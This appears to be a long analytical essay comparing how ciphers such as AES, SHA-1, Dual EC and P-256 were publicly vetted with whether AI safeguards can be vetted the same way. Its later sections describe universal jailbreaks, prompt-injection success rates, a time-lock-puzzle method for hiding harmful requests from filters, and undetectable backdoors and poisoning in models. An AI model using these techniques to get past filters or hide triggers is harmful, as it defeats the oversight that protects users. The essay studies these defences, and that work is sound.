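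Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was "new" and "valid".

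No government or AI company has named the algorithm. Outsiders have inferred it from two pieces of evidence. The first is the NSA's advice, which told operators to look in particular for algorithms missing from its approved suites, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. The agency accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would not be an urgent threat without a quantum computer to run it.

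The list is weak evidence by itself. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. The suite that omits P-256 dates from 2015. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) speculates that the agency dropped the curve because it already knew of the weakness, but the timing alone cannot establish that. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken.

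Better evidence came on 3 December, when Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to reject any website certificate that depends on a certificate authority's P-256 key. Hurst had read the NSA's list cautiously, but Chrome's plan persuaded him that Valsorda was right. Hurst founded Google's certificate authority, which has more certificates to replace than any other. Google also announced the change at a time of year when many companies freeze their systems. A company is unlikely to take on so much work at such a time without a strong reason.

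The size of the weakness is much less certain. Chrome will still accept websites' own P-256 keys for now. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, takes this as a sign that the attack is expensive, because Chrome is blocking only the keys worth most to an attacker. Nobody outside the briefings knows whether the attack extends to Curve25519, which most browsers use to establish keys. Prince told people to assume RSA was affected too, although the NSA still accepts it.

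### How fast different systems can move

By Hurst's count, Chrome trusts 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys. They belong to eight companies, and about 23 per cent of unexpired web certificates depend on them. Google's authority accounts for 15.2 percentage points of that. Hurst explains that Google's authority had good reasons to choose P-256. It made every connection slightly faster, and the larger P-384 seemed to add only bulk, because everyone expected the threat to come from quantum computers, which would break both curves at about the same time.

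Chrome could still give only fifteen weeks' notice because Google can enforce a date through its root programme and most website owners will not have to do anything. Most certificates last 90 days and renew automatically, and more than 99 per cent of the affected ones will expire before the deadline. Every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA, so the replacements will work at once.

Caller ID has only the first of these advantages. American phone companies must sign the caller's number so that the receiving company can check it, and a governance body backed by the regulator could set a date. But 16 of the 19 root certificates use P-256, and all 16 run until 2035 or later. Each call's signature also uses P-256, because it is the only algorithm every company must support. A company that obtains a P-384 certificate cannot use it for calls until the others upgrade their equipment to check the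 new signatures. Hurst warns that if someone learns to forge P-256 signatures before they do, fraudulent calls will be marked as coming from verified numbers.

He found the same curve in 21 of the 24 unexpired roots for mobile driver's licences. The organisation that runs the top level of the Domain Name System plans to create its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, six weeks after Chrome's deadline. The plan predates the warnings. Devices that check their own software at start-up are even harder to change, because manufacturers often build the key for that check into the hardware. The NSA expects some of this equipment to need replacing.

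### Crypto-agility and hybrids

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in deployed systems quickly. It begins with an inventory, since an organisation cannot replace an algorithm it does not know it uses. The NSA also tells buyers to choose equipment with spare memory and processing power, because newer algorithms tend to need more of both. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the episode made agility a more important measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

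Supporting several algorithms also invites downgrade attacks such as Logjam, so an agile system must be able to switch the old algorithm off.

A hybrid combines an old and a new algorithm and stays secure as long as either one is unbroken. The most common one, X25519MLKEM768, establishes one secret with Curve25519 and another with ML-KEM, and both sides derive their keys from the two combined. It takes little computing time, but the browser's key share grows from 32 bytes to 1,216. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in browsers in 2019 as half of a hybrid with Curve25519, so breaking SIKE did not by itself expose those connections.

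Designers added the old curve to such hybrids mainly to guard against a flaw in the new lattice scheme. In December 2026 it looked as though the lattice scheme might instead guard against a flaw in the curve. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually in a hybrid. An attack on Curve25519 would not expose that traffic. The NSA had long opposed hybrids as needlessly complicated, but its new advice allows them because they are the quickest option.

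Signatures can be replaced later than encryption. An attacker who breaks a key exchange in 2030 can read traffic recorded in 2026, but a forged signature is useless against a connection that has already ended. But Valsorda observes that authentication is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key, since an attacker can choose which key to forge signatures with. Size is also a problem, because a secure connection involves several signatures and ML-DSA's are about fifty times as long as P-256's. Chrome plans to support a new type of certificate in which an authority signs a whole batch at once and each website uses a few hashes to prove that it belongs to the batch.

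### Public review and secret findings

Anthropic handled its two discoveries very differently. It showed the lattice attack to outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing everything, so within a day of publication specialists could explain to users why they were safe. For the weaknesses in current cryptography, users have a warning and a deadline but cannot judge either, because they do not know which key sizes are affected or what resources an attack requires. Engineers have been choosing replacements by interpreting what a list leaves out.

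There is a strong case for this secrecy. Researchers could publish collisions in MD5 because a collision does limited harm until someone builds an attack around it. A practical method for recovering P-256 keys would let criminals immediately impersonate websites and forge software updates, while caller ID and many devices will need years to change. Following the advice also requires less trust in the NSA than it might appear to. The NSA's record with Dual EC is a good reason to doubt its word, but the agency is recommending algorithms that outsiders examined in public for years. Anyone who still suspects a trick can adopt a hybrid with little downside, since it is no weaker than the curve people already use.

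The longer-term effect on vetting is more serious. The lack of a published break of AES or SHA-256 is evidence that they are secure only if people who found one would normally publish it. Intelligence agencies always kept their results secret, but most academic cryptographers built careers on publishing. If the most capable codebreakers are now unreleased models at a few companies, and those companies consult a government about what to disclose, the absence of a published attack is weaker evidence than it used to be. Similarly, outsiders cannot check the statement that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards without knowing what the weaknesses are.

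Outsiders may also find it harder to repeat the work. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break encryption, for fear it could "melt the internet". Such restrictions withhold attacks from criminals but leave academic reviewers with weaker tools than the companies have. Both companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

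As a partial remedy, CIRG suggested that AI companies report their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. A company could do this for ML-KEM without revealing anything dangerous about P-256. Such reports would give users something like the tables of attacked rounds that NIST compiled for AES and SHA-3, though users would have to trust the company's account of its effort.

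## Why shared vetting worked, and where it did not

AES has lasted 25 years. Researchers publicly broke MD5, while Dual EC stayed in a US standard for years after cryptographers had warned about it. Mathematical strength explains only part of the difference, and eight conditions explain most of the rest. A component that meets nearly all of them can still turn out to be weak, as SHA-1 did, but outsiders are likely to find the weakness and users are likely to have a replacement.

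### Conditions that depend on the component

Without an exact security definition, nobody can say whether an attack has succeeded. No vendor could dispute the SHA-1 collision, because a collision is defined as two different inputs with the same hash. Certificate authorities (CAs) have rules of conduct but no definition of a trustworthy authority, so Entrust could argue that its faulty certificates did no harm.

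The component should also be small and stay the same. Everyone who has attacked AES since 1998 has attacked the same function, so evidence from failed attempts accumulates. Analyses of TLS 1.3 soon went out of date as the drafts changed, and patching a cryptographic module voids its certificate even when the patch makes it safer.

Shared vetting saves work only if security carries over from one use to another. Confidence in AES carries over to every user and to the protocols built on it, but not to the programs that implement it, as the cache-timing leaks showed. Bernstein made the same point about ML-DSA in a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, writing that compromises often come from "software problems not visible in the specs".

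Finally, anyone should be able to check a break. In July 2026 Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, the candidate signature scheme. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38. The larger versions remained impractical to break, at 2^108 and 2^182 operations. Anthropic posted the result to NIST's public forum the same day, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours later. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the designers had known of the attack since June, so they had had weeks to check the mathematics.

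Critics of Dual EC could not give such a demonstration for the official points. Outsiders cannot check the weaknesses announced in December 2026 either. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that even Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of them through classified channels.

### Conditions that people can arrange

Governments and standards bodies have little influence over whether a component is small or easy to define, but more over how people examine it and what happens when it fails.

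Full publication has to include the reasons for a design as well as its steps. Unexplained numbers made people suspicious of DES and Dual EC, while Rijndael avoided that suspicion because the formula behind its numbers was published. Infineon kept its whole method of generating primes secret, so outside experts could not vet it before the ROCA flaw reached users.

Researchers who publish attacks also need a reward. The cryptologist Berson (2020), in *The AES Project*, thinks the AES entrants took part for the fun of the chase and the indirect benefits of winning. Rivalry helped too. At the first AES conference, Richard Schroeppel, who had entered his own cipher, broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during its presentation. Testing laboratories have weaker incentives to look for unexpected flaws, since manufacturers hire them to test against a fixed standard. Academics had little reason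 to keep attacking Dual EC once they assumed nobody would use it.

Having a body that can compel adoption and removal matters most for removal. Smid recalls that NIST had no authority to force anyone to use its standards, and that for many years federal agencies could waive them. Nechvatal and colleagues expected private companies to adopt AES voluntarily, and many did. NIST's programme validated 45 AES implementations in 2002 and 1,057 in 2018, compared with fewer than 700 DES implementations in thirty years.

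People are much slower to switch off an old algorithm that still works than to remove a certificate authority. The US government will have taken 25 years from the first published attack on SHA-1 to stop buying products that use it, while browser makers removed Symantec in three. Governments are now setting dates for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems must switch to post-quantum key establishment by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031.

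Such deadlines are realistic only if a replacement is ready. SHA-2 was available before SHA-1 was broken, and P-384 before Google turned against P-256, but phone companies have no second algorithm that they all support for signing calls. *Cryptographic agility*, published by Britain's NCSC in December 2026, treats the ability to switch algorithms as part of the post-quantum transition because cryptography is "developing more quickly than we are used to".

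### The cases compared

The grades in this table are judgements. "Part" means that a condition held only for some users, some uses or some of the design.

| Case | Exact definition | Small and fixed | Carries over | Checkable breaks | Full publication | Rewards for attackers | Power to compel | Replacement at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
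| SHA-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes |
| TLS 1.3 | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| Web CAs | No | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| FIPS 140 modules | Part | No | No | Part | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| Dual EC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| ML-KEM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| P-256, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part | Part |

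AES does well but is not perfect. Secure web connections can use another cipher, ChaCha20, but much hardware has only AES built in.

Dual EC fully met five of the eight conditions but was still the worst failure. NIST's power to compel adoption made the failure worse, because its validation rules required manufacturers to use the suspect points. Such power is dangerous when outsiders cannot test the standard.

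Nobody can define or vet a certificate authority, which issues web certificates, as they would a cipher. But browser makers can monitor it through public logs and remove it from their trusted lists, and its customers can switch to another. This has worked tolerably well, though the monitoring never ends and users depend on a few companies to do it.

A component can stop meeting a condition long after it has been widely adopted. P-256 would have scored better a month earlier. The curve has not changed, but if it is the algorithm that prompted the December warnings, the most important evidence about it is now secret.

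### Bernstein's doubts about competitions

Public competitions can provide several of these conditions at once, and NIST's advisers recommended them after the Dual EC affair. Bernstein's *Cryptographic competitions* examines how far they reduce risk. He has entered ciphers in such competitions and organised one, CAESAR, for ciphers that both hide a message and detect changes to it. He can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition. He complains that cryptographers blame each broken algorithm but keep using the process that selected it.

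He puts the risk in a formula. Let p(M) be the chance that somebody publicly breaks a new design within M months, and p(∞) the chance that somebody eventually does. If a competition picks at random among the designs still unbroken after 36 months, the chance that the winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

In Bernstein's hypothetical example, researchers break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first three years and another 10 later. The winner therefore has at least a 10/900 chance, or about 1.1 per cent, of being breakable. Cryptographers worry about a 2^−64 chance that a user picks a weak key, and Bernstein asks why they do not worry more about this much larger chance.

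Overload is one cause of such failures. Few people can break ciphers, and a competition gives them many new designs to attack, so each design may get no more attention than it would have had without the competition. European experts called the effort spent on the five AES finalists "very limited" compared with IBM's 17 person-years on DES. eSTREAM, a European competition for another kind of cipher, selected F-FCSR as one of eight winners. Researchers then found an efficient attack on F-FCSR, and the organisers removed the cipher five months after selecting it.

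Overload also makes speed comparisons unreliable, because entrants struggle to find people to write fast code for every design. One researcher timed Rijndael on a Pentium processor at 1,276 cycles per block, and another team got 320. NIST declined to list the fastest Serpent programs, partly because finding them had taken 1,000 hours of computer time, which is very little for a cipher that the whole world might use. By Bernstein's count, full 32-round Serpent needs about 201 bit operations per bit of message, about the same as the best figure now known for 10-round Rijndael.

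The pressure for speed affects the designs too. The fastest version of a scheme is often the weakest, so choosing the fastest unbroken entries may favour those closest to being broken. After seeing Serpent lose on speed, Bernstein limited his own cipher, Salsa20, to 20 rounds. He accepts that speed matters for security, because people leave slow encryption switched off, but he thinks designers and organisers exaggerate how much speed users need.

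Bernstein suggests setting narrower security goals, extending a competition until new attacks become rare, and recording which lines of attack nobody has explored. He would also measure speed with public software, counting only the fastest program for each cipher because users would choose that one. CAESAR's rules required designers to discuss how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher, and allowed disqualification for private lobbying. A committee of experts could also act on suspicions that had not yet become attacks, though Bernstein admits he cannot prove this works better than choosing the fastest unbroken entry. He argues that barring the NSA from entering would achieve little by itself, because the agency could secretly hire consultants.

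He is also suspicious of academics' incentives, because they are paid to publish and broken systems give them a steady supply of material. The history of AES suggests that this incentive is weaker than he fears, since researchers have written papers about shortened versions of the cipher for more than 25 years without needing the full version to fail.

### Remembering only the survivors

Public vetting may seem more effective than it is because people remember AES and forget the designs that failed. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) provides a way to test this by following all 69 entries to NIST's post-quantum competition. It counts an entry as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to attack than 128-bit AES.

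| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |

NIST kept 10 of the 12 entries that later failed, but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. The calculation treats the failures as independent, which he acknowledges they were not. The same line of attack broke four of the ten, and another two were related schemes that their designers later merged. That leaves about six separate discoveries, too few to establish that NIST chose worse than chance.

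Sceptics are right that new designs can fail even after review. A quarter of the entries that survived about a year of public review failed within the next five years. HAWK had passed two rounds of review before its designers withdrew it. Official selection does not remove the risk either. A European project recommended a signature scheme called SFLASH in 2003, and four years later researchers showed how to forge its signatures in about a second.

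The objection is weaker against long-established standards. Researchers published the failures, and none of the four algorithms that NIST selected in 2022 was among the 33. The figures are a reason to trust AES more than a recent winner, and to check how long and how hard people have attacked a design before relying on it. They do not show that competitions work better than other methods, because Bernstein's study had no comparison group, and SHA-2, which the NSA designed privately, is still unbroken.

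### One standard, one failure

A worldwide standard also gives attackers a single target. An internal NSA history quoted in Bernstein's survey shows that the agency saw this as an advantage of DES, because one influential algorithm "might drive out competitors" and leave the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about. According to the same history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

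Adding more algorithms can improve or weaken security, depending on whether a browser accepts any one of them or requires them all. Suppose that two signature schemes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing over some period. If a browser accepts a signature from either scheme, an attacker needs only one to fail, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. If the browser requires both signatures, as in a hybrid, the chance falls to 0.1² = 1 per cent. The forged MD5 certificate worked because browsers accepted weak signatures as well as strong ones.

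The benefit depends on the two schemes not sharing a weakness. NIST is therefore looking for signature schemes based on different mathematics. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) reports that nine candidates from four mathematical families reached the third round in May. HAWK was the only lattice-based candidate, so its withdrawal left the alternatives to lattices unchanged. CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different foundations, and advises users of NIST's current standards to choose the highest security level each application can support. The cr.yp.to blog adds that an elliptic-curve layer is worth keeping beside the new schemes because their software may have bugs.

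Naming a backup standard also has drawbacks. Smid writes that when NIST considered naming an AES runner-up, many cryptographers preferred to start again if AES failed, because by then someone might have found new attacks on the runner-up too. Dividing a small number of codebreakers among many ciphers would also mean that each cipher is examined less thoroughly. AES's survival is evidence of its security mainly because codebreakers have concentrated on attacking it.

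No worldwide standard has yet failed suddenly. DES, MD5 and SHA-1 weakened in public over several years, which gave users time to move. The December 2026 weaknesses may be a harsher test, and their effect will depend on whether replacements are ready. Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Owners of equipment with an algorithm fixed in its hardware cannot move so quickly, and for them the objection to a single standard is strong.

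### Carrying the lessons to nuclear hot lines

Berson had already tried to apply the lessons of AES outside commercial cryptography. He wrote his 2020 paper for a workshop on nuclear command, control and communications, the systems governments use to direct their nuclear forces. The most likely application was a new hotline between governments.

Berson attributes the success of AES to a clear vision, explicit requirements, trust among the participants and an existing community. Almost all the designers belonged to the same research association and met regularly at its conferences. He asks whether a hot line project could have the same advantages. Rival governments would have to agree on technical interfaces and on how to judge a design. Their engineers would have to trust one another even though intelligence agencies might consider the hot line a legitimate target. The governments would also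 have to resist subverting the project while it was under way.

He gives a cautious "yes" only on community, and only for the cryptographers, who probably know one another already. Military and policy officials would have to join them despite "oceans of distrust". He expects such a project to take years.

But Berson concludes that a new hot line probably needs no new cryptography, because the parties know one another in advance and can deliver their keys by hand. Rival governments can therefore use publicly vetted algorithms even if they cannot repeat the vetting, since AES, for example, works the same way whether or not its users trust each other.

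Berson's four factors explain how NIST ran a good competition, but they explain little about what kind of component can benefit from one. A hot line also includes terminals, software and operators, which differ between countries and change over time. Even if both governments had all four factors in place, they would still have to keep checking those parts separately.

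## Safeguards learned by AI models: can they be vetted like a cipher?

AI developers rely on two main safeguards to stop people from misusing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In refusal training, they show a model many harmful requests with suitable refusals, and adjust it until it refuses similar requests. They also train classifiers, usually smaller models, to screen users' messages and the main model's replies and block anything that looks dangerous. The rule that each safeguard applies comes from its training examples and exists only as the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, with no written version.

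A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. If experts could vet a safeguard as they vetted AES, one developer would publish a classifier, outsiders would attack it for several years, and other developers would then adopt it. Of the eight conditions that made this possible for ciphers, learned safeguards do worst on the four that depend on the component itself.

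### What counts as a break

The first difficulty is stating precisely what a safeguard must achieve, as Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published machine-learning defences, explained in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers who defend an image classifier know that they want the right label even after an attacker has slightly altered the picture. But Carlini said he did not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a language model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise.

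Testers choose workable thresholds instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's classifiers, counts an attack as successful if the resulting answer earns at least half the marks an unprotected model's answer would get. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it works more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Both rules are reasonable, but the same attack could count as a break under one and not the other.

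The lack of a definition mattered in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Techzine's *Fix this code*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the controls, maintained that no jailbreak had occurred. Experts could not have disagreed in this way about a SHA-1 collision, which has an exact definition. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the disputed technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

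### The odds of a successful attack

In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compares when different fields consider a system broken, an idea credited to the computer scientist David Evans. An attack on a good cipher succeeds with probability 2^−128, and cryptographers call the cipher broken if that rises to 2^−127. For computer systems in general, the figures are 2^−32 and 2^−20. For machine-learning defences, they are 2^−1 (one half) and 2^0 (the attack always works).

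The numbers are only illustrative. By the strict standard for ciphers, AES is broken, because the best known attack is slightly faster than trying every key, but this has not harmed its users. Carlini argues that attacks on a cipher can improve enormously before anyone is in danger, while machine-learning defences have no such margin.

Carlini also judged his field to be more like cryptography before the 1940s, when Claude Shannon gave the first mathematical account of what makes a cipher secure, than like cryptography in the 1990s, just before AES. Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may alter an image, for example, but their standard measure of alteration matches human perception poorly.

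A filter with a low failure rate can still be unreliable against a persistent attacker. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the filter would have to stop 99.999 per cent of harmful requests. By contrast, an attacker who makes 2^80 guesses at an AES-128 key succeeds with probability 2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48, or about one in 280 trillion.

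Real attempts to attack a model are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the first rate would have risen to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks, but more attempts still made success more likely.

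A company that runs a model on its own servers may also notice repeated attacks and block the user. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and attack in private. Davies (2025), a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Testing with attackers who adapt

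In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasts AES, which he calls "basically perfect" after six years, with adversarial machine learning, where researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break after more than six years. One cause is that researchers test defences against a fixed list of old attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs a new attack against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to defeat most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

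The 2026 evaluations show large differences between companies. In July, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
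| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros are encouraging but limited evidence. If all 1,000 random combinations fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 300 such combinations (roughly 2^−8) works. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems.

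FAR.AI has turned its tests into a "Minimal Standard", which requires a model to resist these widely available techniques and their combinations. Like the known-answer tests for cryptographic modules, it is better at exposing bad products than at certifying good ones, because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a new attack. A company whose model fails has neglected defences that its competitors already use.

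### Whether a result carries over

Developers replace their models every few months, and each new version needs fresh tests. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the old one, or more. A certificate based on Grok 4.3 would therefore have understated the strength of Grok 4.5's safeguards in biology and might have overstated it in the other areas.

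Jailbreaking results for one type of request don't carry over to other types, or from one company's models to another's. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Breaking a recent model might take 30 minutes or five hours, depending on the provider, Davies said. Model capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributed improvements in resistance to engineering effort.

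That may explain why some developers do well repeatedly. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from the two companies with the best results. The companies' skill and effort seem to have carried over from one model to the next. An outsider who relies on that record is judging an organisation, as browser makers judge a certificate authority.

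Attackers can reuse their work more easily. The experts in the FAR.AI study did not tailor their combinations to any model, yet hundreds of these combinations worked on both Grok and Gemini.

### The conditions that people can arrange

Learned safeguards do better on the conditions for vetting that people can arrange. Attackers have plenty of incentives, since companies pay for reports of jailbreaks and researchers can publish them. Nasr and colleagues attracted more than 500 people to an online contest. Carlini counted over 9,000 papers in ten years on the narrower problem of altered inputs. Those papers brought little progress on defences, so lack of attention is not the main obstacle.

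Publication is harder. Companies describe their classifiers in papers but usually keep the classifiers secret. Testers also withhold successful attacks because criminals could use them at once. Timm and colleagues sent unredacted transcripts only to the companies concerned, which is responsible but means other researchers cannot check the results.

The June export controls showed that a government can take a model out of use within a day, though it had no agreed test for deciding when to do so. A company can also replace a classifier quickly by retraining it and installing the new version on its own servers, whereas changing a hash function means waiting for millions of other people to update. But a new classifier has no record of surviving attacks, and if a company keeps replacing its classifiers, none of them has time to build up that record.

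### What theorems show about filters

Better engineering cannot fix every weakness of a filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast filter on incoming prompts can be reliable. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the usual design, a computer has to square a number repeatedly, with no known shortcut for anyone but the puzzle's maker.

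In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter can spend on one prompt. The filter cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The model behind it has more time, so it solves the puzzle and follows the instructions. The attack relies on hard mathematical problems, which cryptography normally uses to protect the defender.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights while in use, and that the model will solve such puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does this, but concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They have not shown that any particular commercial filter must fail. However, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers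 Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a much simpler puzzle that the models could solve and the filters could not.

A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. For every model, there is another that gives harmful answers which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies only to harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, because a filter for easily recognised harm is easy to build.

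The first theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the developer would then have to make sure that the filter itself behaved well. The developer could also avoid the theorem by letting the filter read signals inside the model, which Timm and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

In June 2026 NIST announced a broader result by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. Building on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, he proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, and he argued that developers must give up "one and done" security. Every cipher also has an input that defeats it, the right key, so the result is less serious for AI than it sounds. AES is secure because finding the key would take too long, and Vassilev's proof does not estimate how long it takes to find a successful prompt.

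### Undetectable back doors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), examines models sabotaged by their makers. In a hypothetical example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's tests, but the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

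Their first construction can add a back door to any classifier. The altered classifier checks each input for a hidden digital signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. A tester who lacks the private key and can only send inputs to the classifier cannot feasibly find one for which its answer differs from the original classifier's. The proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure, but it does not cover testers who can read the model's code.

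The second construction withstands testers who have the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method and tampers only with the initial random numbers. This proof relies on stronger assumptions, including the hardness of certain lattice problems. It covers two simple kinds of model, not large language models.

As with Dual EC, the secret is hidden in numbers that look random. With a trained model, the customer could supply those numbers and demand a proof that the trainer used them, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Further training does not reliably remove a back door, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature-based kind survive it.

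Their work also limits what a testing laboratory could certify. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If someone finds an undetectable back door for that method, they can produce a classifier that looks identical but can be fooled on every input. A laboratory that sees only the finished classifier could not tell whether it had the back door.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common type of attack cannot achieve this secrecy. The attacker plants the back door only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers according to a secret rule. If the training procedure can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install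 it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The result also does not rule out the methods that Goldwasser and colleagues used, because their trainer alters the random numbers or the model itself.

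### TrojAI, the nearest thing to a competition

The closest equivalent to a NIST cipher competition was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to detect hidden triggers in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the final report of the programme, which began in 2020. In each round, the organisers trained a collection of models and planted back doors, or "trojans", in some of them. Research teams submitted software to identify the altered models. The organisers ran it on models the teams had never seen, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

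The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and worked best on small models, when teams had clean and altered examples to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

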